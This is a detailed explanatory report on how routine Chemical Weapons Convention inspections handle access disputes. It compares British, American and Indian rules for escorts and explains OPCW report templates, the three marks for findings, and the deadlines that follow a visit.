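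The inspector would have a much weaker case without the filter. An inspector who only wanted to look around the laboratory would have no ambiguity to clarify, and Part IX provides no other basis for access to the rest of the site. The host might still agree, since the British guide tells companies to expect inspectors to be interested in their laboratories.

### How the laboratory dispute could end

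| Outcome | What happens on site | What the report would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The inspector accepts that the request was unnecessary | No unresolved question |
| Full entry | The team inspects the laboratory | What the team found, if relevant to the mandate |
| Limited entry | One inspector looks in from the doorway, or staff cover equipment before the team enters | What the inspector saw, and any question that remains |
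| Explanation without entry | The company provides documents, photographs or an interview | No unresolved question, if the explanation satisfies the team |
| Refusal | The host provides no access and no adequate explanation | The unresolved question, the host's reasons and any photographs |
| No time left | The host agrees to an extension, or the team leaves the laboratory unseen | Any question that is still open at the end |

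Limited entry and an explanation without entry seem the most likely outcomes. The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), which the Technical Secretariat wrote for the member states' first review of the treaty, describes a policy of making "every effort" to find cooperative solutions and instructing inspectors to be flexible about the host's proposals. Both sides also have good reason to compromise. Letting inspectors look in from the doorway for a few minutes would probably harm the host less than an open question in the report, and the inspectors have to finish their other work by 10 am the next day.

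Both sides could draw on the managed-access rules for challenge inspections in Part X of the annex. The compromises suggested there include looking into a room from its entrance and partly removing a cover from a piece of equipment.

A compromise may end the argument without producing much evidence. From the doorway, an inspector could see whether the laboratory has unusual protective equipment, but not what is in the bottles. A chemical sample would be more informative, and the host could protect the pesticide's formula by restricting the analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals. But the team can analyze the sample on site only if suitable equipment is available. Otherwise the sample has to go to an outside laboratory, which again requires the host's agreement.

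### Why nobody on site can settle it

In a court case, a judge could hear both arguments and order the company to open the door. A routine inspection has no equivalent:

- The team leader can insist that a request is relevant, but has no power to enforce it.
- The escort can withhold agreement, but cannot make the inspectors treat an ambiguity as resolved.
- The company may face penalties under national law if it refuses access, but that is a matter between the company and its government.
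- The Director-General can instruct the inspectors, but cannot order the host to admit them. Paragraph 51 requires the team to notify headquarters of an unresolved ambiguity, but does not authorise headquarters to rule on it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a tie-break for one kind of dispute in challenge inspections. If the team and the host cannot agree on the site's boundary within 72 hours of the team's arrival there, the host's proposed boundary becomes final. The host must still provide some access to the area the requesting state originally specified, within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Routine inspections have no comparable default for a disputed room, and a 24-hour visit would leave little time to use one.

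The inspectors' remedy is therefore to report, and what the report means is decided later. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes inspectors as fact-finders whose work informs a political judgement. Trapp advised negotiators while they drafted the treaty, then spent 13 years in senior posts at the Technical Secretariat. He writes that the Executive Council, a body of member states that oversees compliance from day to day, is central to that judgement, although the treaty is vague about who makes it. Some negotiators thought that each state should decide for itself.

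Paragraph 62 limits the report to facts relevant to compliance "as provided for under the inspection mandate", but it also requires the report to describe how the host cooperated. An escort would therefore have a weak argument for keeping a request out of the report because it fell outside the mandate. The host can attach written comments with its own version of events, and inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can have their observations attached as well.

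If the state cannot clear up an uncertainty when the Director-General asks about it, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council "without delay". The Council can ask a state to fix the problem within a set time, but Trapp notes that decisions of substance require two-thirds of all its members. A dispute about one laboratory would have to become fairly serious before the Council made such a decision. How serious it looks depends partly on which of the OPCW's standard marks the inspection team gives it.

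Other member states may never hear about it. The report is confidential, and the U.S. government points out that the OPCW has to give all states its reports on challenge inspections, but not those on routine inspections. A state that might have requested a challenge inspection of the laboratory could therefore lack the information to do so.

A state can object to any inspector, including one it considers too intrusive, at any time and without giving a reason. The objection takes effect after 30 days. It cannot remove someone from an inspection that the OPCW has already announced, so it would not help in the argument over the laboratory, but it could keep the same inspector away in future. According to the OPCW's 2003 paper, many states had refused individual inspectors, sometimes because of their nationality and sometimes for reasons specific to the person. The paper does not link any of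 the refusals to behaviour on site.

### Documented disputes

By the end of 2002, the OPCW had carried out 1,327 inspections in 51 countries, including rotations of the teams stationed at weapons destruction plants. The Secretariat's 2003 paper describes several disagreements from this period about what inspectors could bring, do or take away. The disagreements concern general practices, and the paper does not link them to particular plants.

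**Equipment (1997–2002).** Hosts may refuse equipment that does not match the OPCW's approved description. When manufacturers stopped making an approved item, the Secretariat sometimes bought a substitute and gave states 30 days to examine it before inspectors used it. Some states did not examine the substitute, then refused it when the team arrived in the country. In October 2002 the member states approved a procedure for updating the equipment list, and in December the Executive Council approved one for revising the technical specifications. These procedures addressed the underlying problem, but the paper does not record how the affected inspections turned out.

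**What a chemical analysis may reveal (to 2002).** The inspectors' main instrument identifies a chemical by comparing its spectrum, a kind of fingerprint, with those in a database. To protect unrelated trade secrets, hosts can ask the team to use only the OPCW's own database. At the strictest setting, the instrument shows how many compounds match an entry but not which ones. The two sides have to negotiate this setting on site.

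The OPCW warned that the restriction could backfire on the host. With fewer chemicals to compare against, the analysis is less certain and in rare cases can produce a false match. A company that restricted the search to protect a pesticide could then have to explain a false match to a nerve agent. These negotiations must have been rare in industry at the time, because inspectors had used the OPCW's own analytical equipment at only one industry inspection by the end of 2002.

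**Samples for outside laboratories (1997–2003).** Despite what the Secretariat called "intense negotiation", member states had still not agreed on rules for protecting the security and confidentiality of samples sent off site. The Secretariat drafted and tested its own procedures in the meantime. Transport was also a problem, and in one trial a sample stayed at the host country's point of entry for more than 15 months. Another trial in early 2003 succeeded but took longer than the 20 days the Secretariat had hoped for.

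**Lists of inspection activities (1997–2001).** Before the treaty entered into force, expert groups listed what inspectors should do at different kinds of site. The member states adopted detailed guidelines for weapons destruction plants in 1997 but never formally adopted the other lists. The Secretariat included those lists in its training manual and later used its experience to develop an inspection manual, which the Director-General approved. The inspection manual gives inspectors a consistent procedure, but an escort can fairly say that the member states never agreed to the lists behind it.

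**Which parts of industry to open (1997–2019).** Some disagreements arise before an inspection begins. Trapp writes that states interpreted the treaty differently, which led to uneven practice in opening parts of the chemical industry to inspectors. They disagreed, for example, on the definition of an OCPF. The commission that prepared for the treaty's entry into force left this and many other issues unresolved in April 1997. At their first review conference in 2003, member states urged the Executive Council to settle the remaining issues quickly, but it had still not finished when Trapp's paper came out in 2019.

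Arguments like the one over the laboratory may be more common than these examples suggest. Routine inspection reports are confidential, and most such arguments probably end in a compromise that leaves nothing to report. The OPCW also had a reason not to publicize disputes. According to Trapp, it treated many failures to meet the treaty's administrative requirements as "implementation deficiencies" because calling them non-compliance might have created political animosity.

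## British, American and Indian rules for escorts

The Convention lets a state object to inspectors' questions and, at most kinds of site, negotiate how far inspectors may go beyond the declared plant. It does not specify how the state should use these powers, so each government has to write instructions for a few officials, who may have only nine working hours on site with the inspectors.

Britain, the United States and India have published their rules or advice for escorts in different kinds of document: a British guide for companies, a binding American regulation, and an Indian training manual for the escorts themselves. This makes it hard to interpret what each one leaves out. If the British guide doesn't cover when escorts should refuse a request, for example, the government may have told them elsewhere.

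### Britain

The British guide has no date. Its file name contains "2016", but it mentions the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which the government created in 2023, so officials must have written or revised it since then. Parts of it are probably older. It gives an average of ten OPCW inspections a year in Britain. The department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) gives about nine a year for the 2010s, but fewer than six a year for 2021 to 2025.

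The UK government gives its escorts four aims without ranking them: to help the inspectors, limit disruption, protect the company's secrets and keep the inspectors within the Convention. The first aim covers only "legitimate" requirements, so the escorts must judge whether to help with a request or resist it.

The usual team of three can make that judgement on technical matters because one member is an adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. At the airport, the adviser and one of the inspectors check the inspectors' equipment together. Porton Down also has experience as a host, since two of the five OPCW inspections in Britain in 2025 took place there.

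Well before an inspection, the officials visit every newly declared Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site large enough for the OPCW to inspect, and explain the procedures and the company's legal duties. OCPFs can ask for such a visit after notice of an inspection arrives. During the inspection, the escorts help the company find the information that inspectors want, ask the inspectors for clarification on its behalf, and advise it on managed access.

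Under the British guide, companies should give inspectors "full and unimpeded access" to the areas they wish to visit, subject to any confidentiality concerns, even if that means unlocking a building or showing them a disused plant. The guide also advises OCPFs to arrange access to their research facilities in advance, although Britain could negotiate over how much access to allow.

The government's warning that routine use of managed access causes suspicion helps explain this. An escort who wants a short inspection has a reason to use managed access only to protect real secrets.

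The law also puts pressure on companies to cooperate. Under section 25 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the Secretary of State (the minister responsible) can issue an authorisation for an inspection. It works as follows:

1. The authorisation describes the area and the type of inspection, and names the inspectors and the head of the escort team.
2. It gives the inspectors, within that area, the rights of access that they have under the Verification Annex.
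3. It allows the escorts to call on the police for help, and the police may use reasonable force.
4. The occupier can ask an escort for a copy, but can't challenge the authorisation in court until the inspection is over.
5. The Secretary of State can change the area after issuing the authorisation.

Section 25 creates the right of entry and section 26 creates the offences, although the guide tells companies that they breach section 25 if they don't give inspectors sufficient access. It is an offence to refuse an escort's or police officer's request to facilitate the inspection without a reasonable excuse, or to wilfully obstruct the inspectors or escorts. Section 26 provides for a fine but not imprisonment. The fine has an upper limit on summary conviction (the less serious procedure) but no stated limit on indictment.

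The first of these offences applies only to requests from an escort or a police officer. Refusing an inspector's request is an offence only if it amounts to wilful obstruction, so the request has more legal force when an escort repeats it. At an OCPF, the escorts can also agree on the state's behalf to access beyond the declared plant. Once they have, the company does not appear to have a veto.

Section 22 of the Act covers information and records for the purposes of the Convention, and the UK government says that a company that fails to keep adequate records breaches it and can be prosecuted. Poor records and insufficient access are also the two failures that the guide links to an "uncertainty", the mark that does the state the most harm. The criminal law thus gives companies a reason to avoid these failures.

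Section 28 allows the Secretary of State to reimburse anyone, including companies, for expenses in connection with an inspection, but does not require this.

### The United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, leads, hosts and escorts inspections at the facilities its chemical weapons regulations cover. Its rules for these visits are in Part 716 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The version in force in April 2026, BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, gives most of the important decisions to one official, the Host Team Leader. The leader decides:

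- whether a request to inspect an area, building, item or record is reasonable;
- whether inspectors may visit parts of the site beyond the declared plant, after consulting the company;
- whether to agree to an extension, again after consulting the company;
- what official comments to make on the preliminary findings, taking the company's views into account.

This is clearer than the British guide about who decides, but "reasonable" can be read in more than one way. Part 716 gives some guidance by limiting each inspection to its stated purposes and requiring inspectors to use the least intrusive approach that lets them finish effectively and on time. They may look at other parts of a site to clear up an ambiguity that arises during the inspection.

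The 96-hour and 24-hour limits are the same as in the treaty. For Schedule 1 facilities, the first inspection has no maximum length, and a facility agreement gives an estimated length for later ones. The host team should try to keep inspections within ordinary working hours, but the end of the working day is not a reason to stop one.

The main difference from Britain is that an American company can withhold consent to the entire inspection, even if its site has a facility agreement with the OPCW. BIS asks for consent when it notifies the company. If the company doesn't agree within four hours of receiving the notice, BIS will seek an administrative warrant, which authorises a regulatory inspection rather than a criminal search.

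The deadlines leave BIS some time to get the warrant. The U.S. National Authority is supposed to send the company written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, and BIS sends its own immediately afterwards. If that takes the full six hours and the company then uses all four of its hours, ten hours have passed. If the OPCW gave only the minimum notice, BIS then has 38 hours left before inspectors reach a Schedule 2 site and 110 hours before they reach a Schedule 3 site or OCPF.

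A company's consent covers any area or item at the facility, interviews with staff, and any records the inspectors need for their task. The company can still argue that a request is excessive, but the Host Team Leader decides, so the company's legal position is strongest before the inspectors arrive.

Part 716 doesn't specify what happens if a company consents to an inspection and then refuses to open one door during it. BIS could presumably treat this as a withdrawal of consent and seek a warrant, but a 24-hour visit might end before it got one. Part 716 also contains no penalty for refusing consent.

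Companies have less freedom to withhold records. They must show inspectors, through the host team, all the material they used to prepare their declarations, going back to the start of the previous calendar year. This applies to every kind of site, so an American OCPF can't use the treaty's requirement for agreement to withhold its records.

The one firm exception is technology covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export controls on military goods and know-how, which nobody may reveal without government authorisation. The company must point out any such technology to the host team. The escorts then have a reason to refuse access to it, even if the request falls within the inspection mandate.

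BIS will also send an advance team, typically one or two days after the OPCW's notice, to help a company prepare, free of charge. After the inspection, the company gets at least seven working days to comment on the final report. BIS then writes to the company about anything it needs to correct, such as a declaration. Within 90 days of the inspection, the company must report its costs from the visit, including any from shutting down production.

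### India

India's rules are in *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority. The manual is undated, but it gives the number of member states as 180 and contains a sample inspection notice from June 2003, so it probably dates from the mid-2000s. Indian practice may have changed since.

The manual gives escorts five main functions. Two concern the smooth running and logistics of the visit. The other three are to keep the inspection within its mandate and the Convention, to protect the facility's confidential information and interests, and to "clarify and remove the doubts and ambiguities" that arise.

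India requires escorts, although the treaty does not. Under section 19(4) of India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000, an enforcement officer must accompany the inspectors, observe all their verification activities and provide any clarification needed to remove an ambiguity.

An advance team goes to the site one or two days early to learn its layout and confidentiality rules. The escorts study the site's past declarations, its inspection history and any facility agreement. They receive the mandate at the airport in Delhi. Officials there check the seals and serial numbers on the inspectors' equipment against the OPCW's information and can exclude items that don't match.

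Escorts should clarify ambiguities by consulting the company's staff and then answering the inspectors' questions. If an ambiguity turns into a dispute about access or confidentiality, they should set up "a formal process" for removing the ambiguity, guided by the treaty and the decisions of its member states. The manual doesn't describe the steps, so escorts have to devise them during a visit that may last only 24 hours. Anything they can't resolve goes into the report for the OPCW and the National Authority to take up later.

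Apart from the equipment check, the manual contains no direct instruction to refuse anything, and instead explains how escorts should negotiate. If inspectors at a Schedule 2 site without a facility agreement want to go beyond the usual areas, escorts should examine the request under the OPCW's model agreement and the managed-access rules for challenge inspections. For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the manual repeats the treaty's requirement for agreement and adds that escorts should keep the company's confidentiality concerns in mind.

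An OCPF inspection can be more demanding than escorts might expect from the manual's description of it as usually "in the nature of a site tour". Under the specimen mandate in one of the manual's annexes, inspectors are to focus on the declared plants but request access elsewhere, if they think it necessary, "for clarification of ambiguities, e.g. absence of any Schedule 1 chemical".

If real mandates contain similar wording, an escort could hardly argue that a request to enter a laboratory was outside the mandate. Inspectors might not need to point to something odd, such as an unusual filter, because under the specimen the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals may itself need clarification. But they would still only have an instruction to *request* access, and the extent of that access would remain subject to agreement.

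The manual's main text correctly gives 96 hours as the limit for Schedule 2 inspections, but a summary table gives 48. An escort who relied on the table might tell the inspectors to leave after half their allotted time.

Under another annex, the host "may propose" that a site tour before the inspection should count towards the time limit. The OPCW's findings template, which the British guide reproduces, lets the team record the tour as part of either the briefing or the inspection period. The two sides therefore seem to settle this at each visit. If an escort at an OCPF gets a two-hour tour counted, it uses up nearly a quarter of the team's nine working hours.

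### The laboratory dispute in each country

Suppose the argument over the research laboratory with the large roof filter took place in each of these countries. The inspector wants to go in, and the company says its contract with a pesticide customer forbids visitors.

In **Britain**, the escort would probably suggest managed access, such as letting one inspector in after staff have covered the labels on the bottles. If the company still refused, the escort could make the request formally, and refusing it without a reasonable excuse would be an offence. The customer's contract might not be a reasonable excuse if covering the labels would protect the secret. A court would decide that much later, so the threat of prosecution would matter more on the day than any judgment.

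In the **United States**, the Host Team Leader would consult the company and decide whether the request was reasonable. An unexplained filter is the kind of ambiguity for which Part 716 allows inspectors to look at other parts of a site. The company's earlier consent would cover the laboratory too. If the company refused, BIS might have to seek a warrant while the 24 hours ran out, so the leader would have good reason to find a compromise or agree to an extension.

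In **India**, the escorts would consult the company, explain the filter and negotiate over access. They would have a clear duty to remove the ambiguity, but the manual gives them no way to make the company open the door. If the negotiations failed, the question would go into the report.

| | Britain | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object to a request | The escorts, for the state; the company raises concerns through them | The Host Team Leader; the company can also withhold consent to the whole inspection | The escorts, after consulting the company |
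| Grounds | The request isn't legitimate, goes beyond the Convention or threatens unrelated secrets | The request is unreasonable, falls outside the inspection's purposes or concerns controlled military technology | The request goes beyond the mandate or the Convention, or threatens confidential information |
| Cost of a refusal | The company risks prosecution and a fine; the state risks an "uncertainty" | BIS has to seek a warrant if the company withholds consent; an open question counts against the state | The state has to settle the open question with the OPCW; the manual mentions no penalty for the company |
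| Settling matters before the report | Escorts help with issues as they arise and can suggest changes to the draft findings | The host team and company meet the inspectors to clarify ambiguities in the written findings | Escorts must try to remove ambiguities during the inspection |

The treaty's own rules on objections and ambiguities apply in all three countries as well.

### Working for the company and the state

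All three governments ask their escorts both to protect the company's secrets and to show that the state is keeping its promises. These jobs are usually compatible, because the company and the government both want the inspectors to leave on time with nothing unresolved. The escorts can help both by finding the right invoice quickly or explaining an odd piece of equipment.

The two jobs conflict when a secret is very valuable. The company and its customer lose if inspectors learn the pesticide's formula, but if inspectors leave with an unanswered question about nerve agents, much of the burden falls on the government, which has to answer to the OPCW and perhaps to other member states. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore conceal more than its government would like.

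Managed access can help escorts protect a company's secrets while still answering inspectors' questions. Covering the labels protects the formula, and letting an inspector see the ventilation and safety equipment helps answer the question about the filter. This doesn't always work, because sometimes the fact inspectors need is itself the secret. Escorts then have to choose between protecting it and answering the inspectors, and the British and American rules give them more power to overrule the company than the Indian manual does.

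Companies may have the opposite worry, that escorts will give away their secrets to get a clean report. The rules offer some protection against this. The British Act makes unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under it a crime, with limited exceptions. American escorts must consult the company before they agree to wider access or a longer visit, and Indian escorts are supposed to protect the company's interests throughout. However, none of these documents gives the company the final decision on a particular request once the inspection is under way.

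An escort who needs a clean report could try to talk inspectors out of recording a problem instead of getting it solved. Britain lets escorts and companies suggest changes to the draft findings, which is a sensible way to correct errors but also gives them a chance to soften the wording. The main safeguard is that the inspectors write the findings and don't have to accept the changes.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that all five British inspections in 2025 ended without unresolved issues. The guide attributes such results largely to the escorts' experience and the companies' preparation and cooperation. That is plausible, especially since officials visit many sites beforehand to explain what inspectors will need. But persuasive escorts could produce the same record, and readers can't tell from a count of unresolved issues how many others were settled with good evidence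 and how many the inspectors dropped.

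## How an unresolved matter is written into the report

Suppose the company still refuses to open the laboratory, and the escort's explanation of the roof filter does not satisfy the inspectors. Their 24 hours end at 10 am on Tuesday. By 10 am on Wednesday they have to write their preliminary findings, go through them with the escorts and the company, and sign them. Over the following days they complete the final inspection report in The Hague. The question about the laboratory goes into both documents, but under different headings.

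Inspectors use standard forms for both the preliminary findings and the final report. The forms for OCPFs are in the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2015). Teams began using them in January 2015 in place of a 2011 set. The new forms have more tables and less narrative, which the OPCW hoped would make reports shorter and more consistent. The OPCW does not appear to have published a later version for OCPFs, and the British guide for companies reprints the same form for the preliminary findings.

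The forms for the other three kinds of site are in the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016). Teams started using the Schedule 1 forms in January 2016 and the Schedule 2 and 3 forms in May. The OPCW's summary for 2017 gives the start date as September, but that was when the OPCW published the forms. The Schedule 1 final report has the same main headings as the OCPF one.

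### From "pending issues" to a mark

The laboratory belongs under "Pending issues" in the preliminary findings. According to a drafting note in the OPCW's form, this section is for ambiguities, unresolved discrepancies, inspection aims that the team could not fulfil and anything else still open. The team includes the host's clarifications and can set out what each side proposed and how the other responded. An entry on the laboratory might record that the team asked to go in because of the filter and that the escort declined, citing the customer's contract. It might add that the company supplied the filter's specifications, but that the team could not tell from them why the laboratory needed it.

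Other parts of the form would reflect the dispute too. One annex lists every building and area the team entered or inspected, so the laboratory would be missing from it, and another lists the interviews. A timeline of the visit has a line for any extension the team requested or the host granted. The OPCW therefore has a record of how often teams ask for more time, but in confidential reports rather than the yearly statistics.

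The team leader may tell the host orally that an unresolved matter could become an "issue requiring further attention" (IRFA) or an "uncertainty", but the Secretariat decides how to classify it only when it prepares the final report. According to the UK government, the team leader first discusses the findings with supervisors in The Hague and may then change the report.

Waiting lets supervisors, who see reports from many teams, treat similar cases alike, and the leader does not have to argue with the host about a label. But the host signs the preliminary findings without knowing for certain how serious the matter will look in the final report.

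| | Preliminary findings | Final inspection report |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when | On site, within 24 hours of the end of the inspection | In The Hague, within 10 days |
| Small corrections to the declaration | Listed among the inspection aims | Listed among the inspection aims and in the summary |
| Open matters | "Pending issues" | "Issues requiring further attention" or "Uncertainties" |
| The host's cooperation | Separate section | Separate section, and in the summary |
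| The host's comments | Annex | Annex |
| Inspectors' differing observations | No set place | Annex |
| Signatures | The team leader and the state's representative | The team leader |

Because cooperation has its own section, the team can report that a host was helpful throughout even though a question remained open, or that a host was obstructive even though the team eventually verified everything.

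The annex for differing observations would be useful if, for example, one inspector thought the filter's specifications were a good enough explanation and the others did not. The preliminary findings have no such annex, so the host might not learn about the disagreement until it receives the final report.

### What the host's signature means

The state's representative has to countersign the preliminary findings. Under paragraph 60 of Part II in the OPCW's text of the Convention, the signature only indicates that the representative "has taken notice of the contents", not that the state agrees with them. The form has the words "Notice taken" above the signature space. An escort who thinks the inspectors had no right to enter the laboratory can sign a page that records the request and the refusal, then explain the objection in the annex for the host's comments.

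The host signs only to acknowledge that it has seen the text, so refusing to sign would achieve little. If signing meant agreeing, the host could hold up the findings by refusing, and the two sides would have to settle their dispute within 24 hours, or at least find wording vague enough to hide it.

In practice, the report is closer to an agreed text than the signature implies. The UK government tells companies that inspectors issue the version for signature once the draft "has been agreed". This is compatible with the treaty, because two sides can agree that a sentence accurately describes their disagreement. The OPCW, the National Authority and the company each get a signed copy.

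The final report needs only the team leader's signature. The host can comment on it but cannot stop the OPCW from issuing it.

### The three marks

The British guide describes three marks for differences between what a site declared and what inspectors verified. The mildest is "gather further information", a confusing name because the inspectors have usually found the information already. This mark matches one of the inspection aims on the OCPF form, which is to gather anything the state should provide in its declarations.

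Typical errors in a declaration are a wrong site name, owner or address, a wrong number of plants, or a wrong production range or product code. These errors are common, especially on first inspections and at OCPFs. The OPCW usually recommends that the site correct them in its next declaration.

An IRFA records a more serious omission or inaccuracy in a declaration. The guide's examples are:

- a plant that carries out declarable activities but is missing from the declaration;
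- declarable activities with scheduled chemicals other than the declared ones;
- considerably inaccurate figures for production, processing or consumption.

IRFAs usually arise at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. The company and its National Authority have to take further action, such as correcting and resubmitting the declarations.

The exact line between these two marks is unclear. In its summary for 2017, the OPCW says "gather further information" typically covers declaration issues that do not amount to IRFAs under the Secretariat's "internal practices". The guide's examples give a rough idea. An OCPF that declared between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes but made 11,000 would have declared the wrong production range, which is on the guide's list for the mildest mark. If a Schedule 2 site declared 40 tonnes but made 60, the error would probably count as considerable and lead to an IRFA.

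The team can record an uncertainty, the most serious mark, when it could not confirm something it came to verify. The guide gives two causes. The team may be unable to do a mass balance because adequate records are unavailable or withheld. Or it may not get enough access to buildings or areas to verify that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals and, above all, does not produce them. Uncertainties are very rare, according to the guide, while the mildest mark is routine.

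The three marks therefore differ in kind as well as severity. Inspectors who give either of the milder marks know what is wrong with the declaration and usually what it should contain instead, but those who record an uncertainty do not know whether anything is wrong. A small quantity that nobody can account for may lead to a more serious mark than a large quantity that the company forgot to declare.

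The laboratory would probably be listed under "Uncertainties", because the site's declaration contains no error that the state could correct and the team lacked the access it needed for one of its aims. The supervisors might still decide that the filter's specifications were enough. The dispute would then appear only in the account of the visit and of the host's cooperation.

### Deadlines after the visit

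Paragraphs 60 to 65 of Part II contain the timetable. The dates in this table apply if the OCPF inspection ended at 10 am on Tuesday 2 June.

| Step | Paragraph | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The team and the host finish the findings meeting and sign | 60 | Wednesday 3 June, 10 am |
| The inspectors complete the final report | 62 | Friday 12 June |
| The Director-General receives the report with the host's comments | 63 | Thursday 2 July |
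| The Director-General asks the state for clarification | 64 | No fixed date |
| The Director-General informs the Executive Council | 65 | "Without delay", once the conditions are met |

The inspectors must send the final report to the state immediately. If they take the full ten days to write it, the state has up to 20 days to comment, although paragraph 63 refers to comments that it "may immediately make". In Britain the final report usually arrives about two weeks after the inspection, which leaves about 16 days. The National Authority and the company use this time to check the report against the preliminary findings. They can comment and suggest amendments, but according to the British guide they seldom do.

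The Director-General must approach the state if the report contains uncertainties or if cooperation between the National Authority and the inspectors fell short of the required standard. A state may therefore have to explain its escorts' poor cooperation even if the team verified everything.

After that, paragraph 64 sets no deadline for the state's answer and no limit on how many times the Director-General may ask. The Director-General must inform the Executive Council only when "the uncertainties cannot be removed" or the facts suggest that the state has not met its obligations. The paragraphs do not specify who decides that an uncertainty cannot be removed, but presumably the Director-General does. An exchange of letters about the laboratory could continue for months before the Council heard of it.

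"Uncertainties" is also the only one of the three marks that appears in these paragraphs, but the rule about unmet obligations could still apply to some IRFAs. States must declare certain plants, so an undeclared plant could suggest a breach. Read literally, paragraph 65 would then require the Director-General to tell the Council about it. The OPCW seems to treat most such cases as errors to correct, which fits Trapp's account that it prefers the term "implementation deficiencies".

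### One plant, three findings

To see how the marks work, take the plant from the earlier mass-balance example. It makes a Schedule 2 chemical. It began the year with 5 tonnes, made 40, turned 30 into other products, sold 12, lost 1 as waste and had 2 left. Suppose that a team visits and finds one thing wrong, which could be an address, an undeclared production line or a gap in the sales records. (The names of the headings below come from the OCPF and Schedule 1 forms, and the Schedule 2 form presumably has the same ones.)

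A company has moved its main entrance to another road, but its declaration still gives the old address. The coordinates are right and the mass balance adds up, so nobody doubts that this is the declared site. On the form, the team writes the old address in the "declared" column and the new one in the "verified" column. It recommends that the state correct the address in its next declaration, and it has no reason to write anything under "Pending issues".

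The final report repeats the recommendation under "gather further information" and goes to the Director-General within 30 days. In Britain, both sides would then close their files. The National Authority enters the new address in the next annual declaration, and if it forgets, the next inspection team will find the same mistake.

**An undeclared production line.** In a separate building, the team finds a line that made 14 tonnes of another Schedule 2 chemical last year. That was enough to require a declaration, but the company had misread the rules and did not make one. The production logs and invoices it shows the team account for all 14 tonnes, with 13 sold and 1 still in the tank.

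The team records the line as a pending issue, and it becomes an IRFA in the final report. The state has to correct and resubmit its declarations for last year and for any earlier years in which the line made a declarable amount. The inspectors would normally have checked the earlier years too. The OPCW can close the file after it receives the corrected declarations.

**Missing sales records.** This time the site has declared everything, but the company lost its invoices and delivery notes when it changed its accounting software. The plant had 5 + 40 = 45 tonnes to account for, and the team can confirm 30 + 1 + 2 = 33 tonnes. The company says it sold the other 12 tonnes to two customers. That may well be true, but the team cannot verify that nobody diverted the material.

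The team records a pending issue, and the leader warns the escorts that it could become an uncertainty. They have until the end of the findings meeting, up to 24 hours after the inspection, to resolve it. If both customers send copies of their invoices in time and the quantities match, the team has no open issue to report.

Suppose only one customer replies, and its invoices cover 9 tonnes. The remaining 3 tonnes appear in the final report as an uncertainty, and the Director-General asks the state about them. The state could look for bank payments, transport documents or the other customer's records. Unless these account for the 3 tonnes, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council.

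The result would be the same if the company had the invoices but refused to show them because they contained its prices. The British guide treats missing and withheld records alike, since the team cannot complete the mass balance in either case. The difference would appear in the section on cooperation. The company could easily have avoided the problem by covering the prices and showing only the quantities.

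The company with the undeclared line gets the milder mark, even though it left 14 tonnes out of its declaration, while the company with the missing invoices declared everything and lost some paperwork. The marks make sense if their purpose is to show the OPCW what remains unknown, because the team has accounted for every tonne from the undeclared line. They are much less useful for judging how far to trust a company.

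### How the OPCW closes an issue

The most detailed published procedure for closing an IRFA concerns Schedule 1 facilities. In early 2013 the Executive Council stressed that the OPCW should handle previously undeclared Schedule 1 facilities and activities transparently, promptly and consistently, and invited the Director-General to put the procedure in writing. This led to the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat's Procedure for Handling Cases of Previously Undeclared Schedule 1 Facilities* (2013), which the Council noted that May.

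That procedure did not apply to undeclared activities that inspectors discovered at a declared facility. The Secretariat covered these in July with the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat's Procedure for Handling Cases of Schedule 1 Activities* (2013).

States send two yearly declarations for such a facility, a forecast of its activities and an account of past ones. The mark depends on which declaration is incomplete. Suppose a laboratory makes 8 grams of a nerve agent in March to test protective clothing, and the forecast omitted this. If inspectors visit in June, they record the omission under "gather further information" and ask the state to declare the production as appropriate. The mark is presumably mild because the treaty does not require states to declare activities they planned after sending the forecast.

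Suppose the state also leaves the 8 grams out of its declaration of past activities, and inspectors discover this the following year. They record the omission as a pending issue in the preliminary findings and as an IRFA in the final report, and they ask the state to amend the declaration. The OPCW keeps the inspection file open until it receives a declaration of the activities.

The British guide implies a similar approach at other sites, since both sides close their files once there are no comments or pending actions. An IRFA can usually end this way without another visit because the inspectors have already verified the correct figures and officials in The Hague can compare the new declaration with the report. However, neither the guide nor the Schedule 1 procedure sets a deadline for the corrected declaration, so a slow National Authority could keep a file open for a long time.

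The OPCW does not appear to have published a comparable procedure for uncertainties, beyond paragraphs 64 and 65. The treaty does not specify what evidence is enough to remove an uncertainty. The state can send documents, and the drafting note on pending issues mentions another possibility, leaving action to a "subsequent inspection team".

How well this works depends on why the matter is uncertain. Missing invoices can turn up a year later and still prove where the chemicals went. The form has a place to record that a document stayed on site in a jointly sealed container, which would let a later team examine it without anyone taking a copy to The Hague.

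Lack of access is harder to make up for. If the company opens its laboratory to inspectors a year later, anyone who had made a nerve agent there would have had time to clean up. Chemical samples might still reveal traces, but a clean sample would not prove that nothing had happened. Decades may also pass before another routine visit to an OCPF. The OPCW could return sooner, but it is best to settle questions about access during the original visit.

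### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

The forms let inspectors record a dispute without accusing anyone. The team can write that it did not enter the laboratory and so could not verify that no Schedule 1 chemicals were there. It does not have to decide whether the company was hiding something or whether the escort interpreted the treaty correctly.

Hosts should be more willing to cooperate because an open question does not count as a finding of guilt. Otherwise, they would have good reason to dispute every sentence or coach their escorts to say as little as possible. An honest government also gets time to find missing invoices, because it can explain an uncertainty to the Director-General before other states hear about it.

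The discussion of the draft is more worrying, because escorts can use it to soften the wording. For example, an escort could ask the team to replace "the host refused access to the laboratory" with "the team did not visit the laboratory". The replacement is also true, but it would not alert a reader in The Hague to a dispute.

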